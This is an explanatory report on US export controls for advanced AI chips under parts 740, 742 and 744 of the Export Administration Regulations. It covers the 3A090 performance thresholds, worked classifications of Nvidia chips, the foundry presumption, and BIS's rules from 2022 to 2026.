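# US Export Controls on Advanced Computing: Parts 740, 742 and 744 of the Export Administration Regulations

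## How parts 740, 742 and 744 fit into the export regulations

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on when a person needs a government license to send goods, software or technology to another country. They are in parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of US agency rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the regulations and decides license applications. Since October 2022, BIS has used the regulations to restrict the supply of advanced AI chips, and computers that contain them, mainly to China. Most of the working rules on those chips are in three parts. Part 742 sets license requirements by item and destination. Part 744 adds requirements that depend on who will receive an item and what it is for, and part 740 lists the exceptions that let an exporter ship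 without a license.

BIS's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In the preamble to its October 2023 chip rule, BIS (2023) cited the Act for the view that national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. BIS gave this as a reason to control a few cutting-edge technologies and leave ordinary trade alone. The regulations are older than the Act. Their present structure dates from March 1996, and passages in parts 736 and 742 still cite the earlier Export Administration Act.

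An Under Secretary heads BIS, with separate Assistant Secretaries for export administration and export enforcement. Other parts of the government can play a large part in its rules. In its press release on the remote access rule of November 2026, BIS (2026) described the text as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. By that account, BIS did not draft the rule, though it has to answer exporters' questions about it.

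### What the regulations reach

Suppose a server maker in Texas sells a few hundred AI servers to a company that runs a data center in Malaysia. The seller must first determine whether the servers are "subject to the EAR", BIS's term for the items and activities within its jurisdiction. According to the *Interactive EAR*, BIS's online edition of the regulations, a person whose item and activity both fall outside that jurisdiction has no obligations under the EAR.

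The servers are subject to the EAR simply because they are in Texas. This part of the law has long been stable. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Items subject to the EAR* (2001), BIS already had jurisdiction over every item in the United States, including goods in transit between two foreign countries, and over every US-origin item anywhere in the world. The servers therefore remain under BIS's jurisdiction in Malaysia, even if someone resells them.

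Foreign-made goods can also come under the EAR in two ways. A foreign product is covered if controlled US parts or software make up more than a set share of it (the "de minimis" level). The foreign direct product rule covers certain items made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. This rule matters a great deal for AI chips, since a company may design a chip in California, have it made in Taiwan and deliver it to a buyer elsewhere in Asia without the chip ever entering the United States. The EAR does not cover items that another US department exclusively controls, mainly weapons under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations.

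The EAR cover items with both civil and military or weapons-related uses, such as AI servers. They also cover purely civilian goods, and military items that do not warrant control under the State Department's rules, according to the general introduction in the Code of Federal Regulations. Lawyers often call the EAR the "dual-use" regulations, though that term describes only the first group.

Exports, reexports and in-country transfers can all require a license. Shipping the servers from Texas to Malaysia is an export. If the Malaysian company later sends some of them to Thailand, that is a reexport, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defined as a shipment or transmission "from one foreign country to another". If the company sells them to another buyer in Malaysia, or puts them to a different use there, that is an in-country transfer. The Malaysian company can therefore need a US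 license for a transaction that involves no Americans.

Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national also counts as an export, called a "deemed" export, even when nothing crosses a border. Deemed exports matter less here than in other areas of export control because the advanced chip requirements in the January 2026 text of BIS's *Part 742* do not apply to them or to deemed reexports.

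### The control list, reasons for control and country groups

Once the seller knows that the servers are subject to the EAR, it has to classify them. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of the commodities, software and technology that it controls by description. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), in which the first digit gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers) and the letter gives the type of item (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology). Advanced chips, defined by performance thresholds, are in 3A090, computers containing them are in 4A090, and the technology for making them is in 3E001. Some products with their own entry elsewhere on the list, such as encryption equipment, are classified in a ".z" paragraph of that entry when they contain a controlled chip. An item that is subject to the EAR but has no entry on the list is classified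 as EAR99 and usually needs no license, though part 744 can still require one.

Each entry gives one or more reasons for control. For most items, an exporter looks up the reason in the Commerce Country Chart, a grid in part 738 where BIS lists license requirements by destination and reason. Two reasons matter for advanced computing.

*National security* covers items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. Most of them also appear on the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. *Regional stability* is a broader reason, based on foreign policy. BIS placed the main country-based requirements for advanced chips under it, in § 742.6(a)(6), which names the ECCNs and destinations directly and makes little use of the Country Chart. Some chipmaking equipment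 is controlled for both reasons. When more than one reason applies, BIS reviews the application under each applicable policy and issues a license only if the application passes all of them.

Destinations come in Country Groups, which BIS lists in a supplement to part 740. Groups beginning with A consist largely of allies and members of export control arrangements. Groups beginning with D mark a particular concern:

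- D:1 is the national security group. For national security items going to countries outside it, BIS's general policy is to approve unless there is a significant risk of diversion to a D:1 country.
- D:4 is the missile technology group. It matters for chips because BIS borrowed it in October 2023 to widen the reach of the chip controls.
- D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, China among them.

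A country can belong to several groups at once, and China is in all three of these. Macau is not in D:5, so the chip rules name it separately. They don't need to name Hong Kong because it counts as part of China for these purposes, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

The October 2023 rule set the country scope of the main chip controls at groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, excluding any country that is also in A:5 or A:6, two of the more trusted groups. Of these three D groups, BIS uses only D:5, together with Macau, to identify companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a country of concern, wherever the company itself operates. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm is therefore in Malaysia under part 742 and also a D:5 company under part 744.

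### One shipment through the three parts

Under BIS's *Part 736*, a person may carry out a transaction without a license unless the EAR require one. Whether a license is required depends on the item's classification, destination, end user and end use, and on conduct such as financing or freight forwarding in support of weapons programs. Part 736 also sets out ten general prohibitions, which turn the requirements elsewhere in the EAR into bans that BIS can enforce with penalties.

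If the Texas servers are classified under 4A090.a, whether part 742 requires a license depends on their destination. The requirement for Malaysia was unclear until 19 November 2026, for reasons explained below. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that BIS issued on that date, added a license requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS cited the risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are excluded, provided certain reports are made. If the Malaysian buyer does not qualify for this exclusion, shipping the servers without a license or a license exception violates General Prohibition One, which covers exports and reexports of listed items to countries for which a license is required.

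Part 744 sets license requirements based on who the buyer is and what it plans to do. A sale can require a license if the buyer is a subsidiary of a Chinese company, is on the Entity List (BIS's register of organizations that need a license for specified items), or intends to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers, a case covered by the new § 744.24. These requirements can apply even where part 742 does not require a license, so a sale of the same servers to a German buyer with a Chinese parent would still need one. If several sections apply to the same buyer, BIS applies the requirements and review policies of all of them. General Prohibition Five makes part 744 binding by forbidding anyone to "knowingly" supply a prohibited end use or end user, and knowledge under the EAR does not require certainty.

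Part 740 contains the license exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship without applying for a license. An exporter can usually rely on one without asking BIS first, but Notified Advanced Computing, an exception BIS created for chips in October 2023, requires the exporter to notify BIS and wait for its answer before shipping. An exporter who uses any exception certifies that the transaction meets all of its conditions. Under *Part 740*, BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any exception without notice, and can order a shipment already under way to return.

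License exceptions can overcome General Prohibitions One, Two (foreign goods with US content) and Three (foreign direct products), and part 740 adds Eight (goods in transit). They generally do not overcome Prohibition Five, so an exporter facing a part 744 requirement has to check part 744 itself for whether an exception is available. For example, an exception that overcomes the license requirement for Malaysia may not be usable if the buyer has a Chinese parent company.

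Part 740 contains no exceptions to two further prohibitions. General Prohibition Seven restricts what "US persons" may do in support of weapons programs and military intelligence in certain countries, even with items that are not subject to the EAR. General Prohibition Ten bars anyone from dealing with an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. The forbidden dealings include buying, storing, using, financing and servicing the item. This may be the most worrying of the ten prohibitions for a data center full of chips with a doubtful history. If the Texas company shipped its servers unlawfully, a bank that refinances them or a technician who repairs them, knowing of the violation, also commits a violation.

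### Statutes, rules, guidance and opinions

Several disputes over the chip controls depend on what kind of document BIS used. Congress passes statutes, which set the limits of what BIS can do. Within those limits, BIS amends the Code of Federal Regulations by publishing rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. A published rule usually opens with a long preamble explaining BIS's reasons, but only the amendments at the end enter the code. Some passages in the code also carry less weight than others. BIS describes its overview in part 730 as "selective, incomplete, and not expressed with regulatory precision", and defers to the parts that follow.

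A *final rule* normally ends the rulemaking process. An *interim final rule* is equally binding from its effective date, but BIS issues it without first publishing a proposal, then takes comments and may revise it. Companies objected to this practice after October 2022, arguing that BIS should consult industry before regulating supply chains that the government does not fully understand. BIS agreed that consultation reduces unintended consequences, but said a six-month delay would have given buyers in China time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. It also said the practice was not new, because most of its rules before the export control reforms of the previous decade were direct final or interim final rules.

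The stockpiling argument is strong for a rule that bans sales of hardware. The drawback is that companies must obey a text that BIS may still rewrite. BIS revised the October 2022 rule a year later, after receiving 43 sets of comments on 78 topics. One commenter had complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but still simplified the chip entry.

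BIS has mostly issued interim rules since then, including *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) and two rules in January 2025. The first of the January rules, the AI Diffusion Rule, extended licensing for the most capable chips to the whole world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarized it at the time. The second, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), was aimed at chip foundries and packaging companies. BIS's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), is a final rule, but its November 2026 rule is interim again. The November rule took effect on publication, whereas most of the October 2023 rule came with 30 days'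 notice. BIS will take comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027.

*Guidance* explains how BIS reads the regulations or means to enforce them, but it does not change the code. An *advisory opinion* is BIS's reply to a particular person who has asked in writing, under § 748.3(c), how the regulations apply to a question. Part 742 directs exporters to this procedure if they are unsure whether another country's controls on chipmaking equipment count as equivalent to the US ones.

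BIS's guidance on the AI Diffusion Rule conflicted with the code. In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime (Holland & Knight, 2026). A press release cannot amend a regulation, so in the official text of 17 January 2026, § 742.6 still required a license to send the most capable chips to any country. An exporter who read only the code would have applied for licenses under a rule that BIS had said it would not enforce, but exporters could not tell from the press release alone which older requirements had survived.

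In November 2025, BIS properly suspended an interim final rule other than the AI Diffusion Rule by publishing a final rule with dates in the Federal Register, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). It took no similar step for the AI Diffusion Rule until November 2026.

In the meantime, companies asked whether the older requirement for Chinese-headquartered firms outside China, in force since November 2023, still applied. That question prompted the guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the requirement still applied. Less than three weeks later, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) clarified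 the guidance and confirmed that ".z" items were included.

Shortly before the May 2026 guidance, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that BIS had not given Congress and the Comptroller General the required notice of its non-enforcement policy. Baker McKenzie (2026) added, in a Japanese-language client alert, that this decision did not change the license requirements that predate the AI Diffusion Rule.

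The November 2026 rule closed that gap by removing most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the code, but it may have opened another. The new rule makes a series of assertions about the legal status of earlier data center deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access, and Morrison Foerster describes these assertions as "contestable". How far they bind anyone depends partly on whether they rest on regulatory text that was in force at the time or only on BIS's present account of it.

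| Date | Instrument | What BIS did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Interim final rule | Created the control-list entries for advanced chips and the computers that contain them, with end-use controls on supercomputers and chipmaking |
| October 2023 (in force 17 November 2023) | Interim final rule | Revised the chip entry, widened the country scope to D:1, D:4 and D:5, and introduced the headquarters test |
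| 5 December 2024 | Interim final rule | Added controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment, and new foreign direct product rules |
| 15 January 2025 | Interim final rule | Set a worldwide license requirement for the most capable chips (the AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced) |
| 16 January 2025 | Interim final rule | Set due diligence rules for chip foundries and packaging companies |
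| 13 May 2025 | Announcement and guidance | Promised to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, and warned about diversion and about AI training for D:5 companies |
| 15 January 2026 | Final rule | Opened case-by-case review for some chip exports to China and Macau (the H200 rule) |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance | Confirmed that the headquarters-based requirement was still in force |
| 19 November 2026 | Interim final rule | Added § 744.24 on remote access, extended country-based requirements to five more countries, and rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

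## Which chips, computers and memory are controlled

Most of the AI chip controls depend on one entry of the Commerce Control List, ECCN 3A090. Paragraph .a covers the most capable processors, and paragraph .b covers a range of less capable processors for data centers. Paragraph .c covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in many AI chips. The other advanced computing entries mostly refer back to 3A090. For example, a server falls under 4A090 because of the chip inside it, so a seller classifies the server mainly by classifying the chip.

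The entry covers processors of almost any design. BIS gives graphics processors, tensor processors, neural processors, programmable logic and custom chips as examples. The same thresholds therefore apply to a cloud company's in-house chip as to one from Nvidia.

### How BIS scores a processor

BIS uses two scores. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

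MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and neural networks consist largely of these operations. Manufacturers count each one as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. An exporter can therefore usually calculate TPP by multiplying the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

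If a chip has different TPP values at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. Many AI chips also have a faster rate for "sparse" matrices, in which some entries are zero. TPP uses the rate for dense matrices, so a seller who calculates it from the advertised rate may overstate it by a factor of two.

The other score is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

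A die is a single piece of silicon, and one packaged chip can contain several. The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the raised structures that chipmakers have used in most advanced processes since the 16/14-nanometer generation. It excludes memory dies and logic dies with older, flat transistors, so a designer can't lower the performance density by adding cheap old silicon to the package.

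| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, and less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, and less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, and less than 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP below 1,600 is outside both paragraphs at any density. From 1,600 up to 2,400, it is outside only if its density is below 3.2. From 2,400 up to 4,800, its density must be below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimeters of silicon even at a TPP of 2,400. Current lithography machines cannot print a single die larger than about 858 square millimeters. The strongest single-die data center chip outside 3A090 would therefore have a TPP just under 2,400 and a very large die. Nvidia's H20, built for the Chinese market, matches that description almost exactly.

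### Five Nvidia chips against the thresholds

The table applies the formulas to Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM version) and H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Outside 3A090 |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 661 | 5,285 | 608.5 | 8.7 | 3A090.a |
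| L4 (data center) | 242.5 | 1,940 | 294.5 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4070 Ti (gaming) | 321 | 2,566 | 294.5 | 8.7 | Outside 3A090 |

For the H100, Nvidia's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. The dense rate is half that, and multiplying it by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the threshold. The 16-bit rate gives practically the same TPP, since the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. The H200 uses the same processor with more and faster memory, so its scores are identical.

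The H20 falls outside paragraph b.1 because its TPP is 32 points, or a little over one percent, below the threshold, and outside b.2 because its density of 2.9 is below the required 3.2. Nvidia made the chip by disabling much of a full-sized H100-type die. The disabled silicon still counts as die area, which keeps the density low.

Neither score accounts for memory, although memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a trained AI model. The H20 has a memory bandwidth of about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, so its TPP understates how well it runs models. BIS did not change the thresholds to address this, but notified Nvidia in 2025 that the H20 needed a license. The H200 rule has its own performance limits.

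The RTX 4090 shows why the highest value matters. Its 16-bit rate is 330 trillion operations per second if the chip keeps its running total in 16 bits, and 165 trillion if it uses 32 bits for more accuracy. The lower rate gives a TPP of about 2,640, so an exporter who used it might conclude that the card was under the 4,800 threshold. The higher rate gives about 5,280, which makes the card a 3A090.a item.

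### Why BIS dropped the interconnect test

The October 2022 version of 3A090 had a different test. It covered chips that both scored at least 4,800 on a measure much like TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The reason for the second condition was that companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and slow links between the chips slow down the whole system.

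Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, versions of the A100 and H100 that had slower links but full processing power for AI work and could legally be sold to China without a license. BIS said it then learned that some chips not covered by the 2022 entry could train AI models nearly as well as those that were. A technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in December 2024, later supported that judgment by describing how its V3 model was trained on 2,048 H800s.

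In October 2023 BIS removed the interconnect condition and added a performance density test. Without a density test, a buyer could replace each large chip with several smaller ones that together did the same work. The new thresholds seem to be based on the A100, since its TPP of 4,992 and density of about 6.0 are just above both thresholds in paragraph .a.

Chip designers can build to just under any published threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20. To stay under the present thresholds, it had to give up about 85 percent of the H100's processing power. The earlier interconnect test was easier to get around, because slower links reduced the performance of the A800 and H800 only slightly.

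### What "designed or marketed for data centers" changes

3A090.a covers the L4 but not the RTX 4070 Ti, although the two use the same type of die and both meet its numerical thresholds. The RTX 4070 Ti has the higher TPP and the higher performance density. A note excludes a chip from paragraphs .a and .b if the chip is not designed or marketed for use in data centers and has a TPP below 4,800. Nvidia sells the L4 for servers and the RTX 4070 Ti for gaming PCs.

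The note does not exempt chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. The RTX 4090 therefore falls under 3A090.a even though it is a gaming card. Its intended use does make it eligible for license exceptions that are not available for the H100.

The note depends on how the chip was designed and marketed, so the buyer's plans do not change the classification. If a company fills a warehouse with RTX 4070 Ti cards to train AI models, the cards are still outside 3A090, even if part 744 requires a license for what the company does with them. But marketing alone can bring a chip under 3A090, as when a designer builds a chip for desktop computers and then advertises it for server racks. It is less clear what happens if only a reseller advertises it that way, since the note does not specify whose marketing counts.

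### Computers, ".z" items, software and technology

ECCN 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain a 3A090 chip. Its paragraphs .a and .b correspond to 3A090.a and 3A090.b. One qualifying chip is enough, and exporters do not add together the TPP of several chips. A server with eight H20s has a combined TPP of 18,944, more than an H100, but is still outside 4A090. Combined totals matter only under other rules, such as the data center threshold in § 744.24.

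In 2022 BIS dealt with products that had their own entries elsewhere on the list through a catch-all for any item that met the 3A090 or 4A090 parameters. Exporters had to work out for themselves which entries that meant. The October 2023 rule replaced the catch-all with ".z" paragraphs in nine entries:

- 3A001.z for certain electronics;
- 4A003.z, 4A004.z and 4A005.z for certain computers and related equipment;
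- 5A002.z, 5A004.z and 5A992.z for information security products, and 5D002.z and 5D992.z for the matching software.

The ".z" paragraphs keep the division between more and less capable chips, so 5A992.z.1, for example, corresponds to 3A090.a. The exclusions also carry over. If the gaming note excludes a chip from 3A090, a computer containing it does not fall under 4A090 or a ".z" paragraph because of that chip.

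Software and technology for developing or producing these items have separate entries. For chips, these are mainly 3D001 (software) and 3E001 (technology); for 4A090 computers, they are 4D090 (software) and 4E001 (technology). The detailed design of an H100-class processor is therefore also controlled, and sending the design files abroad can require a license even if no chip has been made. Processors that do not meet the 3A090 thresholds often fall under 3A991.p, which has far lighter controls.

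### High-bandwidth memory

BIS added paragraph 3A090.c, which controls high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in December 2024. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security BIS Issues Concurrent Rules* described the package containing it as aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI and of its own semiconductor industry. HBM consists of stacked memory dies with thousands of vertical connections. An AI processor needs it to keep its arithmetic units supplied with data, so restricting HBM limits even a country that can make its own processors.

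Memory falls under 3A090.c if its memory bandwidth density exceeds 2, whether or not it conforms to the industry's formal HBM standards. This density is the bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by the area of the package or stack in square millimeters. A stack of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, moves up to 819 gigabytes per second from a package of roughly 120 square millimeters, a density of about 7. A typical GDDR6 chip, the memory in many gaming cards, moves 64 gigabytes per second from a package of 168 square millimeters, a density of about 0.4. Because the gap is so wide, classification is rarely in doubt.

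The classification of HBM can depend on how it is packaged. HBM attached to a simple logic die that serves as its control interface is still classified under 3A090.c. If a chipmaker packages HBM with a processor, and processing is the dominant function of the combined chip, paragraph .c no longer applies and the whole chip is classified as a processor. The H20, for example, contains 96 gigabytes of HBM. Exporting that memory to China as separate stacks would have required a license, but paragraph .c did not apply to it inside the H20.

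### How a chip made in Taiwan comes under the EAR

TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, fabricates the H100 in Taiwan. Under the advanced computing foreign direct product rule in § 734.9(h), the chip can be subject to the EAR even if it never enters the United States. The rule has two parts.

The first test concerns the product. The item must be in one of the advanced computing entries, and it must either be the direct product of specified US technology or software or come from a plant that is itself such a product or relies on a major component that is one. In a chip factory, a major component can be a single American etching or inspection machine that is essential to production. The designer's nationality therefore does not matter, and a processor designed by a British company and made by TSMC is covered in the same way as the H100. BIS wrote in January 2025 that exceeding the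 2022 thresholds would be "extremely challenging" without US technology, software and tools. Where that is true, almost every item meets the product test.

The second part concerns the destination. The October 2023 rule gave § 734.9(h) the same country scope as the main chip controls, and the AI Diffusion Rule extended it to the whole world. BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 but kept this worldwide scope, and Morrison Foerster calls keeping it a "major development."

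Worldwide scope puts the chip under BIS's jurisdiction, but a license is necessary only if part 742 or 744 requires one. Without that jurisdiction, § 744.24 would give BIS much less control over Taiwanese-made chips in a Japanese data center that rents computing power to Chinese companies.

A company further down the supply chain often cannot tell how a chip was made. In 2022, BIS published a model certificate that suppliers can use to tell customers about an item's status, and in 2023 it confirmed that companies may use the certificate for all of the foreign direct product rules.

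The separate de minimis test makes a foreign-made item subject to the EAR if controlled US content exceeds a set share of its value. The limit is usually 25 percent, but it is 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea. Only US content that would itself need a license for the destination counts toward the total. If a German company sells a $100,000 machine that contains $20,000 worth of controlled chips made in Arizona, the controlled share is 20 percent. This test would make the machine subject to the EAR if the buyer were in Iran, but not if the 25 percent limit applied.

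The de minimis and foreign direct product tests work independently. A chip fabricated in Taiwan may have no US-made parts and still be subject to the EAR because of the tools used to make it. For some items, BIS sets the de minimis limit at zero, so any controlled US content makes them subject to the EAR. The remote access control in § 744.24 also has no de minimis level.

### The presumption on foundries and packagers

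A performance threshold works only if the company shipping a chip knows how fast it is, and a foundry often doesn't. In its January 2025 foundry rule, BIS explained that contracts can bar a foundry from analyzing a customer's design file, and that performance is difficult to judge from the file anyway. BIS added that a customer can order a die that doesn't appear to be controlled and have another company package it into a more powerful product. In October 2024, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned out to match one in a Huawei AI processor.

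BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could meet the 3A090 thresholds. Nvidia's L4, for example, has about 36 billion.

The January 2025 rule therefore reversed the burden. In outline, a foundry with a finished chip to ship proceeds as follows:

1. It checks whether the chip is an "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit", meaning a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometer node or below, or with non-planar transistors. This takes in most modern phone and laptop processors as well as AI chips.
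2. If so, it must presume that the chip is a 3A090.a item designed or marketed for data centers.
3. It can rebut the presumption with a datasheet from a trusted designer, or with a transistor count from the company that packages the chip.
4. If it has neither, it must comply with every license requirement for 3A090.a items.

Without the second half of the presumption, a foundry could accept that a chip scored 3,000 and then rely on the gaming note to exclude it from the entry.

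The same presumption applies to "OSAT" companies, which package and test chips for others, but to nobody else. It does not cover finished computers in 4A090. In practice it mostly concerns chips moving from a foundry to a packager or back to the designer.

**The designer's datasheet.** BIS trusts the datasheets of two kinds of designer. One kind, *approved* designers, are on a list in part 740. The first version of the list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek. Designers apply to BIS to join, and an interagency committee considers their compliance record, ownership and ability to prevent diversion. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country cannot join. A refusal creates no new license requirement, and BIS said so to avoid discouraging applicants.

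*Authorized* designers do not need BIS's prior approval. They qualify if they are headquartered in Taiwan or a country in groups A:1 or A:5, have no location or parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and agree to give the foundry certain information. The foundry sends BIS a quarterly report with the designer's identity, a completed vetting form, and the type and number of chips sold.

The original rule granted this general authorization only until 13 April 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications. After that date, a designer counts as authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days after it applied. A company that applies on the last day of 2026 will lose its authorized status at the end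 of June 2027 if BIS has not approved it by then.

In either case, the datasheet must show that the chip is not a 3A090.a item. The H100 is still controlled even though Nvidia is on the approved list, because Nvidia's datasheet shows that the chip is far above the threshold.

If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry can package the chip itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries and attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An approved packager can give the same attestation. The first list of approved packagers had 24 companies, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029, but BIS gave no figure for 2028.

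The foundry or packager can calculate the transistor count by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter. If a process fits 100 million, a die of 250 square millimeters counts as 25 billion transistors, which is under the limit, but two such dies in one package count as 50 billion and exceed it. This method tends to overestimate because real designs rarely fill the whole die at maximum density. In borderline cases, companies may estimate the number from the layout file with standard design software.

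Transistor count is only a rough proxy for performance. A large phone or networking chip can exceed 30 billion transistors without being much use for AI. A chip similar to the L4, with 36 billion transistors and no HBM, could be below the 2029 limit even though its TPP and density put it in 3A090.a. Being below the limit would remove the presumption, but the chip would still be a 3A090.a item, and a foundry that knew its performance could not ignore that.

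The text of the rule has also contained errors. As first published, the license table for 3A090 applied the regional stability control to the entire entry "except 3A090.a", which covers the chips BIS cared most about. BIS corrected this in February 2025, but the corrected version still contained another error. Read literally, the paragraph on what a foundry must presume when it has no datasheet from an approved designer would require the foundry to treat chips *below* 30 billion transistors as 3A090.a items. The preamble to the January rule uses "exceeding", which is the only reading consistent with the attestations.

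### What the remote access rule removed

The January 2025 rule left a gap that Chinese firms could use through shell companies. A firm could set up a design company in Southeast Asia, order chips from a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea, and keep each package under 30 billion transistors. With an approved packager's attestation, the foundry could ship without a license and without BIS knowing much about the customer.

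In November 2026 BIS reduced the ways to rebut the presumption. It described those affected as designers located in destinations for which advanced chips require a license, which now covers designers in China and in the five countries that the same rule added. Morrison Foerster adds that the change concerns chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized, and that the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters can matter as well as the designer's own. Such designers could never use a trusted datasheet, so BIS must have removed some or all of the transistor-count attestations.

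In the South Korean report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 이 (2026) wrote that BIS had drastically cut back the approved packagers' "fast track" for designers in third countries, to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies. 이 expected Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms to lose business.

A legitimate start-up in Penang, Malaysia, might design a networking chip with 12 billion transistors and have it made in Taiwan. Until November, an approved packager's attestation was enough to show that such a chip was not an AI processor. That attestation is no longer available, so the foundry has to treat the chip as a 3A090.a item, and sending it to Malaysia requires a license. The start-up can't become an authorized designer because Malaysia is in neither Country Group A:1 nor A:5. Its best option is to apply for approved status.

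A Chinese designer is barred from both kinds of status, so it has always depended on the attestations, even for a phone chip far below the performance thresholds. Under BIS's policy, honest small designers in the five new countries now face a review that has little to do with the chips they make. BIS evidently accepted this drawback so that it could examine the companies behind the orders.

### The model weights entry

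For a short time, the control list also included the weights of some advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training. The AI Diffusion Rule created ECCN 4E091 for these weights in January 2025. The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless their developers had published the weights.

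BIS never enforced 4E091, the only entry on the list specifically for model weights, and the remote access rule deleted it. A company that sends finished weights abroad therefore no longer has to consider that entry, but the chips used to train the model are still controlled.

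## License requirements by country

Part 742 requires a license to send a controlled chip to any country BIS has listed. At this step, the buyer's identity matters only if the buyer is an American company in one of five countries.

The relevant country for license requirements is the final destination. If a server passes through Singapore on its way to a buyer in Tokyo, the EAR treat the shipment as an export to Japan. The billing address does not determine the destination. In its 2025 fiscal year, Nvidia attributed about 18 percent of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore but shipped less than 2 percent of its sales there.

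### How §§ 742.4 and 742.6 name destinations

Section 742.4 contains the national security controls, and § 742.6 contains the regional stability controls. Most license requirements in § 742.4 are based on the Commerce Country Chart. However, § 742.4(a)(4) requires a license, without reference to the chart, to send certain chipmaking equipment to Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. Section 742.6(a)(6)(i) imposes the same requirement for regional stability reasons.

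BIS did not put a national security control on ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090, so for an ordinary AI chip or server only § 742.6(a)(6) matters. A ".z" product can be subject to both § 742.6(a)(6) and a national security control because it keeps the usual controls of its own entry. For example, an encryption appliance in 5A002.z is still subject to the national security control on encryption equipment, which applies to far more countries than the chip control.

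The requirements apply to shipments "to or within" a listed country, so a company in Riyadh also needs a license to resell its AI servers to another company in the city.

In October 2022 BIS also added a license requirement for some exports from China. If a company headquartered in China uses US design software to develop an advanced chip, it needs a license to send the production technology out of China, for example to a foundry in Taiwan.

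### From China to three country groups

The October 2022 rule required a license for advanced chips only if they were going to China. BIS added Macau three months later (Federal Register, 2023). Macau is part of China but has its own customs territory, and BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) cites the risk that goods sent there would be diverted to the mainland.

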